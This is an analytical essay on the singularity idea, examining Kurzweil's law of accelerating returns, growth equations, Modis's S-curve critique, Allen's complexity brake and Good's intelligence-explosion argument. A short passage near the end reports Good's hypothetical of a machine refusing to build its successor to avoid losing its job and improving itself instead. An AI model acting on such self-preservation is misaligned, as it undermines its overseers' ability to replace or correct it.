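# Kurzweil, Good and Vinge on the Singularity: trend extrapolation, the intelligence explosion and the limits of prediction

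## Three different claims called the Singularity

The technological singularity, or "the Singularity", is a hypothetical point or period at which technology changes human life so radically that the past is a poor guide to what follows. Most versions of the idea involve machines, or enhanced people, with more than human intelligence, but writers agree on little else. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of the term and noted that many writers combine several of them. According to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, the word has gone out of fashion among people who work in that field. The claims behind it have lasted better, and the main ones go back to Kurzweil, Good and Vinge.

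The first of them was the British statistician I. J. Good (1916–2009). During the Second World War he was the main statistician under Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. The two men played chess and talked about whether machines could be intelligent, as Good recalls in a passage reprinted in MacTutor's *Irving John Good*. He later helped to found modern Bayesian statistics and advised Stanley Kubrick on the science of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009). The idea of runaway machine improvement already appears in his report *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), but people usually cite his longer paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good claimed that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses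 any human in all intellectual activities, could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction novelist, gave the Singularity its name. He first used the term on a panel in 1982 and first published it in January 1983, in a column for the magazine *Omni* reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. In the column, he likened the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which no one can see into. His main text is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge claimed that our models of the future fail once intelligence greater than ours exists.

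Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, came to the subject through charts of computer performance. His main texts are the essay "The Law of Accelerating Returns" (2001) and the book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He claimed that technological progress speeds up in a regular way, and that we can extend the measured trends through the arrival of superhuman AI and predict much of what comes after.

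Both Vinge and Kurzweil credit the mathematician John von Neumann as a predecessor. The evidence is a single sentence in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function has no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam is paraphrasing, and the passage does not mention intelligent machines. It follows a remark by von Neumann that people might one day lose interest in science.

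Vinge wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress rather than superhuman minds, which Vinge considered the essence of the Singularity. In a 2001 interview in *Locus* magazine, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said that von Neumann had also expected an unknowable future, but for a different reason. Either very fast progress or superhuman minds could in principle arrive without the other, so the term was ambiguous even before it became popular.

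### Yudkowsky's three schools

*Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a short essay by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is the best-known attempt to separate the claims. It appeared on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. Yudkowsky called the schools accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. For each he gave a fairly modest core claim and a more ambitious strong claim.

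Yudkowsky put Kurzweil in the accelerating change school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which means people are wrong to expect only as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. Its strong claim adds that this change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when new technologies, including AI, will arrive.

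The event horizon takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, from behind which no light escapes. Yudkowsky listed Vinge as its only advocate. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all our social and technological progress so far, so a technology that improves on those brains would make the future different in kind from the present, and much stranger than one with better gadgets. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, anyone who could predict what a superhuman mind would do would have to be at least as intelligent as that mind.

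Yudkowsky named Good and himself as advocates of the intelligence explosion. The core claim is that intelligence is the source of technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. For instance, people with computers wired to their brains would probably use their increased intelligence to design better wiring. Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows or dies out depending on whether each fission sets off, on average, more or less than one other. If each improvement in intelligence leads to 0.9 further improvements of similar size, one initial improvement yields about ten in all before the process dies out. If the figure is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone brings more than a hundred improvements, and the rounds continue until something outside the loop stops them. The strong claim is that this figure is above one, that progress runs at the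 speed of transistors instead of neurons, and that machines become vastly more intelligent than people before they reach any physical limit.

Yudkowsky's main point was that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Under the core claims, accelerating technology makes it more likely that someone will soon improve on the human mind, a better mind would speed technology up further, and the result would be strange. He complained about writers who mash the schools together into "Singularity paste".

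### Moore's law in 2099

His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction about 2099. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that do its computing, doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, based his original projection on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. He projected that the number would double every year for ten years. In 1975, by then at Intel, he changed the rate to every two years.

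The revised figure held up well. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and a large Nvidia chip had 8 billion in 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's page *2015*. That is just under 22 doublings in 44 years, or about one every two years. Intel's *Press Kit* stresses that this is not a law of nature. The projection came true because engineers kept inventing things, partly to keep up with it. Lately they have struggled. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026) write in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* that improvements in chip scaling, power use and cost "have slowed to a crawl".

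Suppose someone in 2007 had extended the trend line to 2099. At one doubling every two years, that makes 46 doublings, an increase of about 70 trillion times. Under the strong event horizon claim, any such figure is worthless, because the forecaster is trying to predict what minds greater than any human's will do. Under the strong intelligence explosion claim, the figure is too low, because the two-year doubling time reflects how fast human engineers work, and something faster would have replaced them long before 2099.

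Yudkowsky did not spell out how the other two schools conflict. If the future after smarter-than-human minds appear is absolutely unpredictable, no one can justifiably predict that machines will rapidly improve to superintelligence and stop only near physical limits.

This grouping may not be neutral, because it is Yudkowsky's own and he was a party to the dispute. In a 1998 collection of comments on Vinge's Singularity, he had defined the Singularity by runaway feedback and declared that his first allegiance was to it and not to humanity. The 2007 essay cites no passage from Good, Vinge or Kurzweil, so the strong claims are Yudkowsky's wording of what other people believed.

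In the same 1998 collection, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already distinguished three claims, which he called "Verticality" (near-vertical progress), "Superintelligence" and "Unpredictability". He asked whether there would have been a singularity if the first two came true and the third failed. Sandberg, who credits Bostrom with the original division, sorts his own nine meanings into much the same three groups.

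The grouping is weakest where it assigns one man to each school. Bostrom distinguished three claims and thought that Vinge believed all of them. Vinge drew on the trend in computer hardware for his forecast, and he expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale, which is close to Good's idea. The following sections therefore check the grouping against the three men's own words.

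### Three kinds of growth

Much of the disagreement is about doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. The doubling time is constant in exponential growth. It keeps shrinking in double exponential growth, but the quantity stays finite at every date. In a finite-time singularity, doubling times shrink so fast that the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date. The table gives an example of each in which the first doubling takes ten years.

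| Kind of growth | Successive doubling times (years) | Size after 10 years | After 19 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 times | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| Double exponential | 10, 5.8, 4.2, 3.2, 2.6 | 2 times | 6.6 times | 8 times |
| Finite-time singularity | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 | 2 times | 20 times | infinite |

Doubling times fall in both the second and third rows, but only the third row's curve ends at a particular date. Each doubling in that row takes half as long as the one before, and 10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on never adds up to more than 20, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. In the second row, the first decade holds one doubling, the next decade two, then four, then eight. After a century the quantity has grown by a factor with 308 digits, but any finite stretch of time still holds only a finite number of doublings,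 so the curve never ends.

One equation covers the first and third rows. Sandberg takes it from the economics of growth:

dX/dt = gX^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant, and the exponent φ (phi) measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is above 1, even slightly, X reaches infinity in finite time. The third row has φ = 2, and X reaches infinity after 20 years. With φ = 1.1 and the same ten-year first doubling, it takes about 149 years. Double exponential growth is faster than growth with φ = 1 but slower than growth with any larger φ, because its percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of X.

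Kurzweil reports that the computing power one could buy for a fixed sum doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by its end. Those figures rule out plain exponential growth. They alone can't distinguish a double exponential from a curve with φ a little above 1, because doubling times shrink slowly in both. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book, Kurzweil works through equations of both kinds and chooses the double exponential. He judges that it matches the trends, and he also argues on physical grounds that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

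None of the three men's claims requires anything to become infinite. Kurzweil states that growth rates stay finite and that the apparent break is an effect of our limited point of view. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Sandberg points out that critics who dismiss the whole idea because nothing physical can become infinite are arguing against a position that hardly anyone holds. He adds that an equation that reaches infinity at some date can still describe the years before it quite well, much as a model of a growing population can be accurate until the food runs out.

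## Kurzweil's argument from the acceleration of technology

Kurzweil explains the falling doubling times of computing by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He means it as a law of evolution in general, with computing as the best-measured case. As he states it in his 2001 essay, the law begins with feedback, in which each stage of an evolutionary process produces more capable methods for the next stage to use. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the previous generation of chips. Because the tools keep getting better, each stage takes less time than the last.

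Another feedback is economic. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it. Kurzweil argues that this increases the growth rate itself, producing double exponential growth.

According to the rest of the law, a method of solving a problem, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, gives exponential growth only until its potential is exhausted. Then a different method takes over and the growth continues. Shrinking the transistors on a flat chip is one such method, and he expected it to reach its limit by 2019 at the latest. He favoured three-dimensional circuits as the successor, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

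He applies this argument to biology too. DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, and once the Cambrian explosion had settled the basic body plans of animals, evolution could work on organs such as the brain. Eventually it produced a species with rational thought and opposable thumbs. Technology then carried the process forward, because technology advances faster than genes can change.

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of technical progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. One gets that total by counting each decade at the rate reached by its end, so that the first ten years count at twice the 2001 rate, the next ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times. If the rate rises continuously instead, the total is about 14,800 years. Either figure is hard to check because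 there is no agreed measure of a "year of progress".

The historian Michael Bess thinks that such claims become absurd if taken literally. In *Appendix L*, he starts from a version in Kurzweil's 2005 book, in which twenty years' worth of progress arrives in fourteen years, the next twenty years' worth in seven, "and so on". If the intervals kept halving, progress would become infinite in 2028, which would be a finite-time singularity. But a rate that doubles every decade yields successive intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years, which shrink more and more slowly and have no finite sum.

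### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It plots the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, on a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The line curves upwards, which means that growth was faster than exponential. The chart is the source of his doubling times of three years from 1910 to 1950, two years from 1950 to 1966 and one year by 2001.

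The machines belong to five hardware paradigms. The earliest were electromechanical calculators of the kind that processed the 1890 US census. Later machines used relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and finally integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last group. Since the trend began decades before anyone made a chip, the habits of the chip industry can't fully explain it. This is a fair answer to people such as Randy Isaac of IBM, whom Kurzweil quotes as calling Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals".

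He found similar curves in other fields. Magnetic storage improved exponentially, although it depends on mechanical advances as well as on chips. Wireless capacity was doubling every 10 to 11 months. His favourite example of how people misjudge such trends is the human genome project. Kurzweil (2005) writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that in 1990 sceptical biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the genome, and expected the whole job to take a century or more. But a project that reads that much in its first year and doubles its output every year finishes in its fourteenth year.

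We think this is good evidence for a long trend in computing, but weaker evidence for a law. Kurzweil used forty-nine machines to cover a century, about one every two years, and he chose famous ones. More importantly, the claim that a new paradigm always arrives in time rests on four past replacements. Better tools make a successor easier to find, but they don't guarantee that one exists.

### The model in the appendix

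In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil tries to derive the shape of the curve from simple assumptions. He uses two main quantities. V is computing power, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is "world knowledge", meaning knowledge of how to design and build computers. The first assumption is that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c₁W

The constant c₁ is the computing power that each unit of knowledge provides. The second assumption is that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

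dW/dt = c₂V

Here dW/dt is the amount of knowledge added per unit of time, and c₂ is the amount that each unit of computing power adds. Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, and the solution is

W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

where W₀ is the knowledge at time zero and e is about 2.718. This is exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/(c₁c₂). Because V is proportional to W, computing power doubles at the same pace.

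The data showed the doubling time falling, so Kurzweil added the second feedback. Let N be the resources spent on computation, and suppose they grow exponentially:

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

The constant c₃ is spending at time zero, and c₄ is its growth rate. Knowledge now grows in proportion to spending times computing power:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

Dividing both sides by W gives the proportional growth rate of knowledge, c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. Adding up that rate from time zero to time t gives the natural logarithm of W/W₀, and therefore

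W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

where exp[x] means e to the power x. One exponential now sits in the exponent of another, so growth is double exponential. Online copies of the appendix garble this formula. The 2001 essay has a different problem. Its solution contains time twice in the exponent, which makes it an exponential of t², and under that formula the growth rate rises in a straight line instead of exponentially.

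Kurzweil calls the assumption that V is proportional to W conservative because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. For example, a better circuit multiplies the speed gained from a better processor design.

The model fits the shape of Kurzweil's data but overstates the effect of spending. It makes the growth rate of computing power proportional to spending. The doubling time in Kurzweil's data fell from three years around 1930 to one year around 2000, so the growth rate tripled. Spending on computation should therefore also have tripled, growing by 1.6 percent a year. But there was hardly a computing industry in 1930, and *The Singularity Is Near* puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005. If research had responded to money as the equations assume, computing would have sped up far more than it did. A realistic version would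 need steeply diminishing returns to spending.

The model also has no term for human researchers. It assumes that knowledge has grown in proportion to computing power since 1910, as if computers had been doing the research.

The appendix has another route to the same result, which doesn't depend on spending. Kurzweil suggests that the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of the number of users, and that knowledge may behave in the same way. That gives

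dW/dt = W + W ln W

where ln is the natural logarithm. The exact solution is W = exp(Ce^t − 1), with C fixed by the starting level. (The appendix gives the slightly simpler exp(e^t).) Either way this is double exponential growth. But Kurzweil offers little reason to expect pieces of knowledge to benefit from one another as users of the internet do, beyond the fact that the resulting curve resembles the data.

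### A steep stretch of a smooth curve

Kurzweil defines the Singularity in the 2005 book as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". During this period, the curve of technological progress looks almost vertical. In the 2001 essay Kurzweil calls the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history" but writes a few paragraphs later that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". The two statements are compatible because only people with unenhanced brains, unable to keep up, would see a break, while those whose thinking had sped up along with the technology would experience rapid but continuous progress.

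This is why Kurzweil's argument requires humans to merge with their machines. He expects scientists to work out how the brain functions, with the help of robots the size of blood cells that scan it from inside, and to reproduce its methods in much faster hardware. People would then add this hardware to their own minds. The biological part of our thinking would stay roughly as it is while the nonbiological part kept growing, until nearly all of our thinking was nonbiological. Kurzweil writes that after the Singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine, but he still regards the result as a human civilization because he thinks going beyond our limits defines our species.

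Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the one before. The first is physics and chemistry, followed by DNA, brains and technology. The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch, in which technology and human intelligence merge. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from Earth and turns matter and energy elsewhere into computing material.

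In his 2005 talk Vinge listed Kurzweil's book under "soft takeoff", a transition that takes years and whose beginning and end may be open to debate, which seems right. But the merger doesn't follow from the law. The equations are about the price of computation, and cheap computation could just as well run in machines unconnected to anyone's brain. If brain interfaces lag far behind AI, most people would be in the position of Kurzweil's unenhanced observers, for whom the break is real.

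### The choice of milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart titled "Countdown to Singularity", which covers major events from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. The gap shrinks from two billion years between the origin of life and the first complex cells to fourteen years between the personal computer and the Web. The points fall close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

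Readers might suspect that Kurzweil picked the events to fit the trend. To address this, his book includes a second chart that combines fifteen lists of key events, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The line on this chart is thicker but has the same slope. A third chart shows 28 "canonical milestones", which the physicist Theodore Modis obtained by grouping similar events from the different lists.

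Modis disliked Kurzweil's use of his work. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of the book, Modis (2005) complained that it lacks scientific rigour because Kurzweil did not define his terms precisely, check his data carefully or estimate the uncertainties. Two of the fifteen lists are Modis's own, and they may not be independent of the others.

The fifteen lists show that the line isn't a result of Kurzweil's personal taste, but they can't rule out a bias that all the compilers share. Suppose a historian picks one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million, and so on down to ten years ago. Each gap is then 90 percent of the age of the earlier event, and the points form a straight line whatever the events were. Everyone knows more about recent history than about the distant past, and so will tend to produce a list of this kind. Grouping the events removes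 disagreements about dates but leaves this bias in place.

Modis accepts the milestones as data but thinks they follow an S-curve rather than an exponential, which would mean that the rate of change is near its peak and will soon fall. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he revisits his original forecasts with twenty more years of data. Under the exponential trend, new milestones were due in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. The S-curve puts the next one at around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

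This is a real test, but its result depends on Modis's judgement that nothing after 2000 qualifies as a milestone. A historian writing in 2050 might well include the large language models of the early 2020s. In that case, one of the three milestones predicted by the exponential trend would have occurred, and the one predicted by the S-curve would have come about ten years early.

### The missing knee

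Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that information technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. But exponential curves have no knee. If something doubles every year, its graph for 2010 to 2020 is identical to its graph for 2000 to 2010, except that the numbers on the vertical axis are 1,024 times as large. Both graphs appear to take off in their last few years, because the position of the apparent knee depends on where the graph ends.

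Kevin Kelly's essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, uses this to argue against the whole idea. If the Singularity is the nearly vertical part of an exponential curve, then it is close at every date. The same argument applies to the countdown chart, which stops about thirty years before the book appeared. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended its line to the present, it seemed to put the Singularity at that moment. Kelly remarks that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was happening then. Kelly reposted the essay twenty years later with a note that he still considers the Singularity an illusion.

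In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) conceded that an exponential "looks the same everywhere". He rejected Drum's extension, arguing that a straight line can be extended only on an ordinary time axis and that the countdown chart was meant only to show acceleration. His main answer was that the level a curve has reached matters even if its shape doesn't. Only a few thousand scientists cared when the early internet grew from 10,000 to 80,000 computers, but when it later grew from 10 million to 80 million in the same amount of time, it changed the world.

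We find this answer reasonable, but it means Kurzweil can no longer use the curve alone to show when the Singularity is near. He has to show separately that some particular level of technology would be transformative, and for that he relies on estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain.

Kelly's argument is also weaker against a double exponential, where the doubling time keeps falling and eventually drops below fixed human time spans, such as the years it takes to train an engineer. A date at which computers double in power several times during a university course would be special in a way that no date on a plain exponential is. How much this helps Kurzweil depends on whether doubling times do keep falling.

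### S-curves within S-curves

Modis's main objection is that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, starts from the logistic equation, which biologists use for rabbits in a fenced field. Growth is proportional both to the size already reached and to the room that remains. The result is an S-curve:

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

M is the ceiling, t₀ is the time of the midpoint, and α sets the steepness. Early on, the curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. According to Modis, the difference becomes obvious when growth reaches about 13 percent of the ceiling. Total US oil production fitted an exponential well until 1951 and an S-curve afterwards.

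Kurzweil agrees that every single technology follows an S-curve, but he claims that new paradigms turn a series of these curves into one continuing exponential. Modis replies that the series also follows an S-curve. Italy's railways, for instance, were built in three waves that together formed a larger S. According to Modis, the small S-curves get longer until the middle of the large one and then get shorter. So when products replace one another faster and faster, he takes it as a sign that the underlying technology is nearly exhausted, while Kurzweil takes it as a sign of acceleration.

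Kurzweil also accepts that growth has physical limits. In the 2001 essay, he expects them to matter within a couple of centuries, but not in the twenty-first. The disagreement is therefore about how far away the limits are, and data from the early part of an S-curve are very little help in estimating that.

Modis concluded from oil, Moore's law and world population that a trend at its "knee" can grow by at most a further factor of about 14, and that growth of this size in any of Kurzweil's variables would not be alarming. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, the year he announced the knee. Modis's limit was therefore too low by a factor of about 800 for computing power per dollar, the variable that matters most to Kurzweil's argument.

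His forecast for the internet was also too low. He expected the share of people online outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33 percent for at least a decade or so. According to Kurzweil, smartphones and social media connected a majority of the world's population by 2024, which would be impossible if two-thirds of the people outside those regions were still offline. These failures show how easily someone who fits an S-curve can put the ceiling too low, though they don't refute the general point that every trend ends.

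### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted for the sake of argument that hardware would keep improving, but questioned whether software would keep up. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, which lays out their argument in steps, lists three ways to get the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

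Their central idea is a "complexity brake". As quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they write that the structure of the human brain gets harder to understand as we learn more, because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. Even a complete map of the brain would not be enough. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compare it to a diagram of a bird's anatomy, which does not show an engineer how the bird flies. In terms of the growth equation dX/dt = gX^φ, they claim that φ is below 1, at least for brain science, so progress is slower than exponential.

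Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, answered within days. He complained that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book, because the article cites only the 2001 essay and ignores the arguments about software that Kurzweil had made since then. The most important of these, which he had summarised in his reply to Kelly, is that the genome contains the design of the brain and amounts to only 30 to 100 million bytes without its many repetitions. The design must therefore be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, with its trillions of connections. Most of the variation that neuroscientists find would then result from a few rules applied repeatedly, partly at random.

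The genome argument limits how much there is to know about the brain's design, but not how hard the design is to work out. A short set of instructions can be very difficult to interpret, particularly when it works only inside a living cell. A newborn's brain also needs years of experience before it can do most of what interests AI researchers.

AI advanced mainly through systems built from scratch. In the 2024 book Kurzweil describes a "complexity ceiling" in older AI systems, which followed rules written by human experts. When programmers corrected one mistake, they caused others. With n rules there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations that might go wrong, so thirty rules allow about a billion. Neural networks learn from data instead, and they have produced models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which write essays and computer code and pass bar exams. Their developers did not need a detailed understanding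 of the brain. The complexity brake may well apply to neuroscience, but it did not stop AI. Kurzweil had mainly expected progress to come from reverse engineering the brain, which in 2001 he called the "most compelling scenario" for obtaining the software.

### The case as restated in 2024

*The Singularity is Nearer* keeps the law but states it more narrowly. Kurzweil now describes it as the tendency of information technologies to get exponentially cheaper, because each advance makes it easier to design the next. Computing remains his main example, and he adds that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent, a factor of more than 30,000.

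Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity has also changed. In 2001 and 2005 he defined it mainly by the speed of change. In the 2024 book, it is the event in which people merge with AI by connecting the upper layers of their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud, multiplying their intelligence millions of times. He still dates it to around 2045. *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of the book in The New Republic, also treats the merging of human and artificial intelligence as his signature idea.

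Kurzweil has also moved the steep part of the curve. In 2005 he thought that the knee was just beginning, and he now writes that we entered the sharply steepening part in the early 2020s. Each book places the bend close to its own publication date, as we would expect from Kelly's argument. Kurzweil could reply with the same argument from levels, which is stronger now because AI affects billions of people, as it didn't in 2005.

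The most interesting change is in the data. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his chart of computing curved upwards on a logarithmic scale. The new chart, which starts in 1939, shows what he calls a "roughly straight line". He gives the current doubling time of price-performance as about sixteen months, where the earlier books had one year. The 11,200-fold increase from 2005 to 2023 is consistent with this, since it amounts to about 13.4 doublings in eighteen years. Yearly doublings would have produced a 262,144-fold increase, and doubling times that kept falling would have produced a larger one.

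Growth has still accelerated a little over the whole period. Kurzweil also reports that a dollar buys around 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Together the two figures imply an average doubling time of about twenty months between 1959 and 2005, compared with sixteen since. The yearly doubling he reported around 2000 was therefore either a temporary burst or an overestimate. Exponential growth in price-performance has held up well for more than eighty years, but the evidence for a double exponential, which the second feedback in his law was meant to explain, is now much weaker than it looked in 2005.

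## Good's argument that machines will design better machines

Kurzweil's case depends on a trend continuing, but Good's uses no data on past progress. Good supposes that a machine surpasses people and considers what it could do. If his reasoning is sound, it would hold even if technology had never sped up before.

### The argument in 1959, 1962 and 1965

The earliest version of the argument is one paragraph near the end of the 1959 report, which is mostly about the perceptron, an early artificial neural network. Good imagined a machine able to design a better one, and guessed that the first machine might cost $100 million. Once people set it to that task, he wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work any more.

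Von Neumann and Turing had expressed related ideas before Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the dangers of AI, quotes a 1949 lecture in which von Neumann discussed machines that build other machines. He thought that such a machine can only build something simpler than itself if it is below a critical size, but that above this size each machine can build something more complex, and the process "can become explosive". Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers" once they had started to think. Good had discussed machine intelligence with Turing during the war, so he may not have reached the idea entirely alone.

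The next version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, is a chapter in a 1962 collection. It describes a machine with the potential of a very gifted baby. People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and much more economical machine. Good wrote that medicine and other pressing fields would then make giant strides every month. Machines would also cooperate better than people do, he argued, because human committees communicate through speech, which is slow, while linked machines could act as one.

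The 1965 paper added the definition that made the argument famous. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". With that definition, the argument looks almost like a proof:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
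3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than any human could.
4. Those machines could design still better ones, and so on, which would produce an intelligence explosion.

The first three steps are safe, since the third follows from the definition. Good then moved to the intelligence explosion in the same sentence and called it unquestionable. The fourth step needs more support than he gave it, because a machine that designs better than people do will not necessarily design something better than itself.

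The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasons that if humans designed the first machine more intelligent than they are, it can't be better than the best machine humans can design. Because the machine is a better designer than humans, it can improve on their best design, and so can build something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, which is a better designer than the machine that built it.

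But this argument uses "humans" in two senses. Good's definition compares the machine with one person at a time, while large teams design computers and rely on a whole industry to do it. A machine could outthink every individual engineer and still contribute less than all of them together. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, describes a similar objection, which he loosely attributes to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, a single AI would hardly matter beside an economy of seven billion people, and AI would progress mainly through the work of that economy.

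Good's papers suggest that the explosion would start when machines as a group outdid human researchers as a group, because he expected a great many machines that could link themselves together. How soon that happened would depend on the price of each copy of a machine, and Good had enormous prices in mind.

He also considered a machine that refuses to build its successor because it does not want to lose its job, an idea he took from a science fiction story. He replied that the machine could improve itself instead by acquiring new equipment. This is a good answer for a machine that fears replacement, but not for one that has no interest in becoming more intelligent.

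### The price of a genius

The four steps do not establish how quickly the explosion would happen. Good expected it to be sudden largely because of a separate argument about cost.

In 1962, Good thought the main problem might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. By analogy, he expected going from a lizard to a baby to multiply the cost many times over, but going from an ordinary baby to a baby Newton to add only a small percentage.

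In 1965 he used the same idea to answer B. V. Bowden, a British computer pioneer who had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for twice the price. The two estimates, neither of which Good calculated, are compatible because even Newton's intelligence falls well short of ultraintelligence.

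Good's reply to Bowden implies that the first machine worth buying would already be ultraintelligent. Good suggested that $100 billion might be enough to simulate all the neurons in a brain, at ten dollars each. If a machine with ordinary human abilities had that price, nobody would buy it, because an employee is far cheaper. For $200 billion, however, a buyer would get a machine that could do what no employee can do at any wage. Good valued such a machine at a million times the economist John Maynard Keynes, whose worth to the world another author had put at £100 billion or more. He added that the value might be negative, since the machine might do harm. On these assumptions, the world would go directly from having no human-level machines to having one far above the human level.

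This argument depends on intelligence being something that can keep increasing. Good knew that this might be wrong. In a note to the 1962 chapter, he wondered whether a brain with more than a certain number of neurons would become impossible to organise, as businesses and countries can when they grow too large. That would explain why people are not more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that a larger head would make us top-heavy, and that neurons may already be as small as they can be without too much noise in their signals. Machines don't have to support a heavy head, so if he was right about the cause, they could keep growing.

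Yudkowsky also argues from evolution, pointing out that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, although he calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". This is some evidence that intelligence doesn't become drastically harder to increase around the human level. But evolution and engineering involve different difficulties. Natural selection took a very long time to produce eyes and legs, and almost no time to produce people who can do long division, yet long division turned out to be easier for machines than seeing or walking.

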